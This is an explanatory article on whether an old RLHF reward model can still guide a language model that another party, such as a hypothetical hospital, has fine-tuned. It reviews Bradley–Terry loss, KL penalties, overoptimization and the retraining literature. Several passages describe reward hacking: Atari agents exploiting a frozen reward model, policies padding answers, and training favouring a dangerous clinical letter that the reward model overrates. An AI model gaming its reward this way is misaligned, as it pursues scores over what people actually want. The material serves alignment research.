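# Using an old reward model on a language model that others have fine-tuned

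## Reward models, and what changes when others fine-tune the policy

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare some of a language model's answers, the developer fits a reward model to those comparisons, and the reward model then scores far more answers than people could read. The language model whose answers are scored is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions.

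A reward model is fitted to people's comparisons of outputs from particular policies. A developer who changes the policy can gather new comparisons and refit the reward model. Often, though, another company fine-tunes a released assistant by training it further on the company's own data. The old reward model then has to grade outputs unlike those that people compared. Researchers disagree about what to do next. Some would retrain the reward model on new comparisons, and some would keep it as it is. Others would correct it with calculations from existing data, or set it aside and repair the language model directly.

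### From comparisons to scores

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built reward models for one narrow task, summarizing Reddit posts. For each post they gathered candidate summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the policy before any reinforcement learning, and the post author's own summary. Hired labellers compared two summaries at a time and picked the better one. Each comparison produced a preference pair, which is two responses to the same prompt with a label marking the better one. The team published 64,832 of these pairs. The labels are noisy. On a subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

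The step from pairs to scores uses a formula much older than language models. The Bradley–Terry model has served since the 1950s to rate players in board games and sports, as Sun, Shen and Ton note. It gives every player a positive strength p and puts the chance that a beats b at p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)), so a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. If each strength is written as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, the formula becomes

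P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In RLHF the "players" are two responses to the same prompt, and r is the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues made theirs from a copy of their summarizing model, to which they added a final layer that outputs one number. They then adjusted its parameters to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs:

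loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

Suppose the prompt is a question about how to bring down a fever, and the half-trained reward model scores response a at 1.2 and response b at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a labeller picks a is σ(0.8), or about 0.69. If the labeller did pick a, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, and training widens the gap slightly. If the labeller picked b, the loss is −log 0.31, or about 1.17, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient on the scores a little more than twice as large.

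The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would therefore give the same probability and the same loss, and Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, makes this point for the general case. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the constant added to their scores could even differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing until someone fixes the scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, fixed it by normalizing the scores of the starting policy's outputs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Anyone who later treats a score above zero as good is comparing the response with the average output of a policy that may no longer be in use.

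The usual test of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs that it ranks as the labels do, where random guessing would score 50%. The measured accuracy holds for pairs like those in the test, and training does not directly constrain the scores of responses unlike any that labellers compared. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they had trained their reward model on a small number of comparisons from a fairly narrow range of summaries, and that they did not know how far one could optimize a policy against it before its scores became useless.

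### Three uses for the scores

The most modest use of a reward model is to score a policy by sampling its responses to a set of prompts and averaging their rewards, perhaps to compare two versions of an assistant. Averaging largely cancels random errors, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as one towards long answers.

In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change, but what the user sees depends on the reward model, including its mistakes.

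In reinforcement learning the reward model changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become likelier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard reason for not maximizing the score alone: the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the policy moves away from a chosen reference policy, usually the one that training started from. For a response y to a prompt x, the quantity to maximize becomes

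R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability of the response under the policy in training, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference policy, and β sets the price. If training has made some response 20 times likelier than it was, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.05 the response loses 0.15 points of reward. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which is zero when they behave identically. According to the RLHF Book, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a penalty of this type.

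Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for their KL penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs from becoming too different from those the reward model was trained on. The second reason depends on the reference policy's outputs being close to the reward model's training data, as they are in ordinary RLHF.

Even so, training can lead to overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against one reward model with weaker and weaker penalties, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labellers' preferences.

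Mapping that curve in detail with human labels is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on most of these pairs, then optimized policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-N and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

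In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted much like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from the same rise and fall, and points out that the safe distance must also depend on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. In all of this work, the policy changed because someone was optimizing it against the reward model.

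### A hospital fine-tunes an assistant

Suppose a developer trains an assistant with RLHF, releases it and keeps the reward model. A hospital then fine-tunes the assistant on clinical notes so that it can draft discharge letters. In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) call this common arrangement "release and fine-tuning" and distinguish two routes. The developer may publish the weights (the numbers that make up the model), or keep them and offer fine-tuning as a service through a programming interface (API).

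The released assistant is the original policy, and the hospital's version is the modified policy. The modified policy writes more like a clinician, but it may have lost some of the behaviour the developer trained into it, since fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the data are harmless. The hospital, the developer or a contractor wants to realign it, which means restoring the intended behaviour while keeping the clinical skill.

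The old reward model looks like the natural tool, because the developer fitted it to judgements about that very behaviour. It is now a stale reward model, one trained on outputs of an earlier policy than the one it judges. (Engineers who run sampling and weight updates in parallel, in "asynchronous" training, also speak of staleness, but they mean samples that a slightly older version of the policy wrote, which is a different problem.)

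*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) considers distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, a worse problem for the reward model than for the policy. Encouragingly, it says that fine-tuning can in some cases recover a damaged policy if the reward model is still intact. In the hospital's case, the reward model's weights are the same but its inputs have changed, and people dispute whether it is still intact in the relevant sense.

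What anyone can do about it depends on who holds what.

| | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Yes | Only if the developer published them |
| Modified weights | Only if the fine-tuning ran through its API | Yes with published weights; through an API, only the use of the model |
| Reward model | Yes | Only if the developer shares it |
| Old preference pairs | Yes | Probably not |
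| Fine-tuning data | Only if the hospital uploaded the notes | Yes |
| Labellers | Contract workers, mostly without medical training | Clinicians, if they can spare the time |

Neither column is complete. Collecting labels on the modified policy's outputs requires access to that policy and people able to judge what it writes. The hospital is more likely to have both. Reweighting the old preference pairs to resemble the new outputs requires the pairs, which the developer has, and the probabilities that both policies assign to the responses. Comparing the two sets of weights to undo part of the change requires both sets but no reward model.

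The old pairs are the hardest item for outsiders to get. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert reports that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Buying new data is slow and expensive. Lambert's example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with deliveries spread over six weeks. For this reason, many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model, which puts them in much the same position as a hospital that borrows the developer's.

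### Movement towards the errors and movement regardless of them

The hospital's fine-tuning and a round of reinforcement learning both move the policy away from the reward model's training data, but they differ in what determines the direction of that move.

Reinforcement learning against a reward model favours responses that score well, whether they are good or just overrated. Gao and colleagues consider a simple case where the score equals true quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise both follow bell curves of equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better in quality. The other point is noise. Noise of this kind shrinks the gains in quality but never reverses them. Gao and colleagues attribute reversals mainly to outputs outside the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training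 pairs, the reward model would reward length itself, and the policy would keep writing longer answers well after the extra length had stopped helping.

The hospital fine-tunes the assistant to predict the next word of clinical notes, and the reward model plays no part in that training. The reward model may still misjudge the assistant's outputs, and may do so consistently. Stiennon and colleagues found that when an edit improved a summary and made it shorter, their larger reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges. A reward model with that bias would probably underrate a terse, correct clinical note, so the assistant's scores would fall as it learned to write tersely. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model would instead teach the assistant to pad its outputs, because padding raises the score. The reward model can score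 the hospital's outputs too high or too low, whereas optimizing against it favours outputs that it overrates.

The KL divergence between the old and new policies is a poor guide to which situation is worse. Reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own samples, so each update stays near what the policy already does. Supervised fine-tuning trains on a fixed body of text that, as the RLHF Book explains, can be arbitrarily far from the policy's present outputs. The hospital may thus move the assistant further than a typical RLHF run would. Yet Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise the KL divergence without raising either the reward model's score or the true one, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Their curves describe policies under optimization, so they can't be used to work out from the hospital's KL divergence how much quality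 has been lost.

The distinction lasts only until somebody optimizes against the reward model again, as realigning the assistant by reinforcement learning would. The search for high scores would start from the modified policy, among outputs for which the reward model had few or no training pairs. Leike and colleagues reproduce an example from Atari games, in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's reward kept rising while its actual game score plummeted. Game-playing agents are very different from clinical assistants, and an agent trained from scratch has more to explore than a fine-tuned language model, but both cases combine an old reward model with a new policy and no further human feedback.

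The KL penalty gives weaker protection here than in ordinary RLHF, because both possible reference policies have a drawback. If the reference is the modified policy, the penalty preserves the clinical skill but keeps the assistant close to outputs that the reward model's training did not cover. If the reference is the original policy, the penalty pulls the assistant back towards outputs that the training did cover, but it also penalizes everything the hospital taught the assistant.

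## The view that the reward model must be retrained on the new policy's outputs

Neither reference policy solves the hospital's problem, because the reward model's training pairs include few outputs like the modified policy's. The direct remedy is to collect fresh labels, meaning preference labels on the modified policy's outputs, and refit the reward model to them. Clinicians would compare pairs of discharge letters written by the fine-tuned assistant, and the refitted reward model would then score letters much like those it was trained on.

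Fresh labels are expensive, and the developer may already have many old ones. The case for retraining is therefore strongest if no number of old labels can replace fresh ones.

### Why unlimited old data may not be enough

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make that case for ordinary RLHF, where reinforcement learning moves the policy away from the outputs that labellers compared. Write θ for the reward model's adjustable parameters and Θ for the set of all values they can take, so that each θ in Θ is one possible way of scoring responses. Then define two average losses:

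- L_old(θ) is the average of −log σ(r_θ(winner) − r_θ(loser)) over pairs that the old policy writes and people label.
- L_new(θ) is the same average over pairs that the new policy writes.

Let θ_old be the member of Θ with the lowest L_old, and θ_new the member with the lowest L_new. Training on unlimited pairs from the old policy leads to θ_old. To judge the new policy, one would want θ_new, and

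L_new(θ_old) ≥ L_new(θ_new).

This inequality holds by definition, since nothing in Θ has a lower loss on the new policy's pairs than θ_new. The interesting case is when it is strict. If some member of Θ matched human judgement exactly, it would have the lowest possible loss on both policies' pairs, and the two sides could be equal. Ackermann and colleagues assume that no member does, which they consider the normal situation. Every θ then makes errors somewhere, and the θ that best fits the old policy's pairs makes them on responses that the old policy rarely writes, where they add least to the loss. If the new policy often writes those responses, the same errors add more to the loss on its pairs.

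Statisticians call this covariate shift under model misspecification, meaning that the inputs have changed and no model in the class being fitted matches the truth. Collecting more old labels reduces sampling noise but not this error, because the reward model only gets closer to θ_old. Even unlimited reinforcement learning against θ_old may produce a worse policy than training against θ_new would.

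Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, and a reward model can learn only one of two rules, "longer is better" or "shorter is better". The original policy writes answers of 50 to 150 words. Labellers always pick the longer one, so the reward model learns "longer is better" and its pairwise accuracy is 100%. After someone fine-tunes the policy, it writes answers of 250 to 400 words. People always prefer the shorter of these, so the reward model's accuracy falls to 0%. Retraining it on a few comparisons of the new policy's answers would teach it "shorter is better", but adding a million more comparisons of the original policy's answers would not, because labellers would pick the longer answer in all of them.

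For example, suppose "longer is better" adds 1 point per 100 words, "shorter is better" subtracts 1 point per 100 words, and the answers in each pair differ by 100 words. On the modified policy's pairs, "longer is better" scores the winner 1 point below the loser, for a loss of about 1.31, while "shorter is better" has a loss of about 0.31. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would have a loss of 0.69, which is better than the old rule's.

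Retraining finds the best rule in the class, but that rule may still be useless. If the modified policy were equally likely to write any length from 100 to 300 words, and people minded 50 words too many exactly as much as 50 too few, either rule would be right half the time, no better than chance.

### What a richer reward model could learn from old data

The example works because the reward model can represent so few functions. Suppose it can learn any quadratic curve, that the true score of an answer with L words is −((L − 200)/100)², and that labellers choose between answers with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. They then pick a 100-word answer over a 50-word one 78% of the time, and a 150-word answer over a 100-word one 68% of the time. These rates imply that the first 50 extra words add 1.25 points and the next 50 add 0.75. A quadratic curve fitted to these differences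 continues the decline, to 0.25 for the next 50 words and −0.25 for the 50 after that. It therefore peaks at 200 words, even though labellers saw no answer longer than 150.

This is a fragile way to learn about long answers. It fails if real preferences stop following the curve somewhere past 150 words, and it depends on labellers being somewhat inconsistent. Perfectly consistent labellers would have picked the longer answer every time, and the old pairs would then have been compatible with a peak at any length above 150 words.

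Leike and colleagues say that a reward model with enough capacity and infinite data "from the right distribution" can learn the correct reward function, in the extreme case as a lookup table. A lookup table can't extrapolate, so it needs examples of everything it will have to score. An old policy would eventually supply them, since a language model gives every possible response a probability above zero, but a finite set of old pairs may not contain a single 400-word answer.

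Actual reward models are large networks and can represent far more than two rules about length. How badly they are misspecified has to be measured, since the inequality does not determine it. Ackermann and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with a deliberately tiny reward model, which had one hidden layer of four units and was trained to imitate a bumpy reward surface in two dimensions. It was accurate around the initial policy. As reinforcement learning moved the policy, accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward rose for a while and then declined. They reweight the old pairs instead of recommending fresh labels, which they consider costly and slow. The weights, called importance weights, measure how much more likely an output is under the new policy than under the old one.

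### One score for every response

A reward model still gives each response a single score, however large its network is. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows that this restriction alone can make a reward model depend on the policy that wrote its training pairs, even if the model can assign any score to any response and is trained on unlimited labels.

One of their examples has three answers, A, B and C, and three groups of people of about equal size. The first group prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent on every other pair. Across the whole population, B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each two times in three.

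No three scores can reproduce that circle. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting reward model reproduces something else, each response's average win rate against the policy that supplied the pairs:

average of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = average of P(people prefer y to y′),

where both averages run over responses y′ that the policy writes. If the policy writes A, B and C equally often, each wins half its comparisons and all three get the same score. Now let the policy write A 80% of the time and the other two 10% each. B wins most often, because it beats the common answer, and C wins least. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.96 points above C, which amounts to predicting that people prefer B to C 72% of the time. In fact 67% of them prefer C. A policy that wrote mostly C would give the order A, C, B, which is right about B and C and wrong about A and B. Retraining in this case moves the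 mistake to a comparison that matters less for the current policy, which is useful, though it falls short of correcting the reward model.

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. Its ideal output is the share of people who prefer the first response, no matter which policy wrote the pair. They conclude that developers who run several rounds of RLHF must retrain a reward model from scratch each round, but could keep a preference model and add new data to it.

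That contrast is sharper in the ideal case than in practice. Munos and colleagues concede that with limited data or an approximate model, a preference model may also depend on the policy that generated its data, since it will be most accurate where the data are densest. Their theorem also applies only when no set of scores fits the population's preferences exactly. If such a set exists, unlimited data from any policy that can write all the relevant responses will recover it. Their experiments, on a summarization task, compare training algorithms, so they don't measure how much a reward model loses by depending on old pairs.

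### Laboratory practice from 2018 to 2024

Developers were updating reward models before either argument appeared in this form. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips less than two seconds long. In most runs, the annotator was a program that consulted the true score. The full schedule had 500 comparisons at the start and 6,300 more during training. The later comparisons used clips from the agent's latest play, so the reward model's data changed as the agent did.

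The frozen reward model that Leike and colleagues describe comes from work by Ibarz and colleagues. For each of the nine games, they trained new agents on the frozen reward model from the best run. The new agents did significantly better in none of the games, although a finished reward model should have made learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they learned to exploit loopholes in the reward model. When feedback continued during training, the annotator could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the feedback was frozen.

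Where a frozen reward model did damage, the new agent had probably taken a different route and reached situations that the first agent had never entered. A shortage of good play in the training data is a less likely explanation, because each frozen reward model had data from an entire successful run. The hospital's reward model is in a similar position, since its labels cover the outputs of one policy, which another company then fine-tuned. However, a fine-tuned assistant starts much closer to its predecessor than an untrained agent does, and in six of the nine games the frozen reward model did no comparable damage.

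A year later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* tested the same idea on text. During one reinforcement learning run of 2 million samples, the team retrained the reward model 19 times, each time on all the labels collected so far. They gathered labels quickly at first and more slowly later, so that by the halfway point they had three quarters of those planned for the run. For comparison, they trained another policy "offline", against a reward model whose labels all came from the starting policy. Both had 60,000 labels. Human judges preferred the summaries from the policy with the refreshed reward model for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.)

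On two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, refreshing made almost no difference, and the judges preferred the refreshed version 50% and 52% of the time. The team suggested that these tasks needed very little data. The summarization figures are also uncertain, because in the same set of comparisons a policy trained with 60,000 Reddit labels won only 40% of the time against one trained with 30,000, which the team attributed to noise. The experiment is still the closest this early work comes to a controlled test of fresh against old labels on language, though the policy changed through reinforcement learning rather than fine-tuning by others.

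Continuous retraining was hard to run. A bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training stopped all three, and by the time the team identified a careless labeller, some of that person's labels had already gone into the reward model. The team recommended working in batches, an approach known as iterated RLHF, which means collecting labels on the current policy's outputs, retraining the reward model, freezing it while training the policy, and then collecting labels again.

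Meta did this for the Llama 2 chat models, which it released in 2023. It gathered human comparisons every week, more than 1.4 million in total, and trained five successive RLHF versions of the assistant. Before each new round, its developers collected preferences on outputs of the latest versions because, they explained, a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if its training data leave out the new policy's outputs. To vary what annotators saw, they drew the two responses in a pair from different variants of the model. They also kept older public preference datasets in the training mixture, since they had seen no harm from them and hoped the extra variety would help the reward model generalize.

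*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its mathematical language model, gives the same reason more cautiously, saying that an older reward model may no longer be good enough to guide the current policy. The researchers sampled new solutions from the current policy and continued training the old reward model on them, mixing in 10% of earlier data so that it would retain what it had learned. They then made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty and resumed reinforcement learning. Two rounds of this improved results on two mathematics benchmarks, mostly in the first round.

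It is unclear how much of that gain came from the fresh reward model, because each round also changed the reference policy and added more training. The labels were also unusually easy to produce. DeepSeek used a rule that checked whether a solution reached the correct answer, so a new batch required no human judgement. A hospital has no such rule for judging whether a letter is clear and suitably cautious.

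OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek each controlled the policy, the reward model and the labelling, and each had changed the policy through its own reinforcement learning. The hospital would have to get these three from different owners. It would probably also change the judges, since the developer's contract workers made the old comparisons and clinicians would make the new ones. Ackermann and colleagues compare two policies under the same human preferences. If clinicians want different things from a letter than the contract workers did, an improvement after retraining would come partly from using the new policy's outputs and partly from applying the clinicians' standard, and a single pairwise accuracy figure could not separate the two.

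### Rewards and critics since 2025

DeepSeek moved away from learned reward models in 2025 when training its reasoning model R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) relays the company's reasons. The developers found that learned reward models may suffer from reward hacking (the exploitation of their errors) in large-scale reinforcement learning. They rejected models that score individual reasoning steps partly because those would also need a retraining pipeline. Dropping the reward model makes sense where a program can check the answer, and it eliminates the problem of staleness. DeepSeek's choice also suggests that repeated retraining had become burdensome, even for a laboratory that knew how to do it.

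Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, kept a learned judge for its 2025 model Kimi K2 but found a cheaper way to refresh it. According to Kimi's announcement, the model "acts as its own critic" on tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing a research report. The blogger aakashkumarnain summarizes the procedure in *Kimi K2*. Moonshot first trained the critic on public and in-house preference data. The critic then ranks K2's responses by comparing them in pairs against written criteria, which makes it closer to the preference model of Munos and colleagues than to a reward model that scores each response separately. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating the critic with the current policy's attempts at problems whose answers a program can check.

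K2's critic gets new data without new human labels. The data come from checkable problems, but the critic's judgement matters most on problems that can't be checked, so the method relies on improvement carrying over from the first kind to the second. For the hospital, a program might verify that the doses in a letter match the patient's record, but it is unknown whether practice at spotting wrong doses would make a critic better at judging tone.

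The word "critic" causes some confusion in this literature. In many reinforcement learning systems it means a value function, a network that estimates the reward a half-written response will eventually earn. That estimate depends on how the current policy would finish the response, so developers update the network throughout training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with the reward model, which developers hold fixed during policy optimization so that the objective stays the same. A laboratory that trains its critic continuously may therefore still hold its reward model fixed. Research on agents uses the word more loosely. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), the critic is a model that reads an agent's attempts and their official score and suggests improvements in words. The paper proposes updating the critic and agent together,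 and *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) proposes the same for written grading criteria.

Other recent work corrects the reward before training starts. *Reward Engine* (2026), a system for agents that use tools, looks for counterexamples to a reward, checks every repair against all the cases found so far, and then freezes the result while it is in use. This protects against known errors but not against errors that only a changed policy would reveal, which are the ones that worried Ibarz and colleagues.

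*Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) gives direct evidence that a frozen judge can guide some further training. The researchers trained a language model to propose ideas for machine-learning experiments. The only reward came from a frozen critic that voted on whether each idea would improve results, and no experiments checked its votes during training. The policy still improved, most clearly on a graph-generation task, so a judge can be useful without being retrained at every step. However, the runs that varied the number of votes lasted only 40 steps, which gave the policy little time to move away from the kinds of ideas the critic could judge. The hospital's fine-tuning may have already moved the assistant far from the old training pairs before the reward model is used to score its letters.

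## The view that a good reward model can be kept

Fresh labels are worth paying for only if the old reward model's mistakes would do damage, and they might not. Many mistakes have little effect on training. A reward model trained on broad data may already score outputs like the modified policy's accurately, and a KL penalty may keep the policy among outputs that the reward model scores accurately. The research behind these reasons studied ordinary reinforcement learning and off-the-shelf assistants, so how far each reason applies to an assistant that a hospital has fine-tuned is uncertain.

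### Errors that hardly affect training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines which of a reward model's mistakes change the outcome of policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. It analyses a much simplified "linear softmax" policy that answers a single prompt by choosing from a finite list of outputs. Each output has a fixed vector of features, and the policy has one adjustable weight per feature. The weighted sum of an output's features is its logit, and the output's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Training follows the exact gradient of the average score in tiny steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples.

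Their Proposition 1 describes how each logit moves. If the feature vectors all have length one and are perpendicular to one another, it reduces to

rate of change of y's logit = π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) is its score, and V is the policy's current average score. An output that scores below average has a negative rate, so training pushes it down. V never falls during training, so an output that starts below average stays there. It therefore hardly matters whether the reward model gives a poor letter −0.4 or −0.9 if both are below average. The exception is the best output of all, which the policy may never learn to write if the reward model scores it that low. When outputs share features, a low-scoring output can also rise along with similar outputs that score well.

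An output that the policy almost never writes has a π(y) near zero, so its score barely counts either. Proposition 2 puts a number on this. Suppose the reward model is right about every output except a few, on which it is wrong by at most Δ. Train one policy on the reward model's scores and an identical one on the true rewards, for a time T. The probabilities that the two policies give to any group of outputs will differ by at most ε if the starting policy gives the wrongly scored outputs a combined probability of no more than

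2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T)),

where B is the length of the longest feature vector. This limit shrinks exponentially with training time. With B and Δ equal to 1 and ε at 0.01, it is about one in a million for T = 1 and one in 24 billion for T = 2. Errors on commoner outputs may be harmless too, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The guarantee itself covers only very rare outputs or very short training.

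Some scoring mistakes even help training. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stall for an arbitrarily long time on a mediocre output that it writes often, while the best output stays rare. In one simulation, the best output was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. With accurate scores, the policy moved to the mediocre output and got stuck there. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre output at −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

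They also trained four small language models against 13 reward models, which they chose to cover a wide range of scores on the benchmark RewardBench 2. They used a separate reward model as the ground truth. They compared ordinary pairwise accuracy with a version that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when the worse response scores below the policy's average. This version was usually better at predicting which reward model would improve a policy most. Giving less weight to responses that the policy was unlikely to write did not help consistently. No version's correlation with the true improvement reached 0.4, and other properties of the scores, such as their variance, also matter. The experiments give some support for ignoring errors on low-scoring outputs, but much less for ignoring errors on rare ones.

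### How fine-tuning can make a harmless error harmful

Whether an output is rare or scores below average depends on the policy. Suppose an assistant can respond to a request for a discharge letter in three ways, and the reward model badly overrates one of them. The table applies the simplified formula above to this example.

| | Complete letter | Vague letter | Fluent letter that omits a drug change |
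|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| Reward model's score | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Probability under the original policy | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| Initial change in logit, original policy | +0.150 | −0.150 | +0.001 |
| Probability under the modified policy | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Initial change in logit, modified policy | +0.018 | −0.210 | +0.192 |

The original policy's average score is 0.30. Training raises the complete letter and lowers the vague one, almost exactly as it would with a correct score for the third letter. The modified policy's average is 0.42, and training now pushes the dangerous letter up more than ten times as hard as the complete one. With the correct score of −1, training would have pushed it down. The reward model is the same in both cases. (Even the original policy would eventually come to write the dangerous letter, because it has the highest score, but its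 rarity would delay this for a long time.)

A low score can stop protecting against the dangerous letter in the same way, because the policy's average score can fall below it. Suppose the reward model gives the letter 0.2 instead of 0.9. The original policy's average is 0.30, so training makes the letter less likely. The modified policy writes fewer complete letters, so its average is only 0.14, and training makes the dangerous letter more likely.

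Fine-tuning can also make an overrated output rarer, but there is reason to expect more harm than help. The reward model's errors do little damage under the original policy because they tend to involve outputs that this policy rarely produces. The hospital's fine-tuning makes some of those outputs more likely. Shang and colleagues themselves say that a reward model's effectiveness inherently depends on the policy. Their results are a good argument for keeping a reward model after light fine-tuning, but a weak one once the assistant regularly produces outputs it used to produce one time in a thousand.

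### Reward models trained on many policies and tasks

The hospital might do better with a reward model whose training covered so many policies that the modified one resembles some of them. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, built one called POLAR by training it to tell policies apart. For each opening passage of text, they picked two of 184 language models at random. The first model wrote two continuations and the second wrote one. POLAR was given one of the first model's continuations as a reference and learned, using the Bradley–Terry loss, to score that model's other continuation above the second model's. This stage needed no human labels, and the 7-billion-parameter version used 3.6 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in it.

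The team then fine-tuned POLAR on 150,000 prompts, each with three responses that people had ranked. The best response served as the reference, and POLAR learned to score the second-best above the worst. POLAR therefore measures how well a response matches a reference that somebody supplies.

With POLAR-7B as the reward model, reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3. The best conventional reward model in the comparison, which was ten times larger, raised it to 49.6. Another policy, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, started at 56.5. A conventional reward model fitted to the same human rankings brought it to 59.7, adding references brought it to 60.8, and adding the stage that distinguishes policies brought it to 63.2, so exposure to many policies accounts for a little over a third of this policy's improvement.

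However, three of the four policies that Dou and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, including the Llama model, were in POLAR's pool. The fourth, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, was not, but 78 of the pool's 184 members were intermediate checkpoints of its base model. The pool also contains base and chat versions of many models, so POLAR's training covered some of the changes that developers make by fine-tuning, but no pool would contain a hospital's private version of a model.

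POLAR also needs a reference for every prompt. Dou and colleagues had strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write references for 1.25 million training prompts. The hospital would need a good letter for each case. Those letters would be new information about what clinicians want, so the hospital would be doing more than reusing an old reward model. The style of the reference matters too. In one example, the question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference is a single correct sentence. A correct sentence with different wording scored −1.3. A correct answer that first spelled out the word scored −6.5, not far above the wrong answers, which scored between −9.5 and −10.9. POLAR might penalize a good clinical letter just as heavily if the reference were in a general assistant's style.

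Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, tried to make a reward model generalise more broadly by also training it on unlabelled responses. GRAM is a generative reward model, a language model that reads a prompt with two responses and predicts the letter A or B to show which is better. It resembles the preference model of Munos and colleagues. GRAM first learned to write both responses, from 400,000 pairs without their labels. It then learned to predict the labels, with a target of 90% confidence instead of 100% to discourage overfitting.

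GRAM's accuracy was 70.4% on test pairs from the same collection as its training data, barely above the 69.3% of a conventional reward model trained on the same labels. On RewardBench, a separate benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning pairs, it scored 85.1%, against 74.1% for the conventional model and 80.0% for a plain generative one. In best-of-N sampling, the quality of the responses that the other reward models selected began to decline when N passed roughly 55, and GRAM largely avoided this decline.

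The accuracy tests varied the datasets and tasks but did not isolate a change of policy. For reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the base model themselves instead of using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because they thought Meta's undisclosed fine-tuning created a data shift incompatible with their dataset. A developer who used their own reward model on the hospital's assistant would face the same kind of undisclosed change. The best-of-N test did use the Instruct version, though, and GRAM worked well there.

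GRAM's results may be a better argument for retraining on a few thousand labels than for not retraining. With 3,000 labels on summaries, it ranked summaries with 75.6% accuracy, close to the 77.8% of a reward model trained on 92,000. If the same were true for clinical letters, the hospital could afford the labels.

### Moving a reward model from Llama to Mistral

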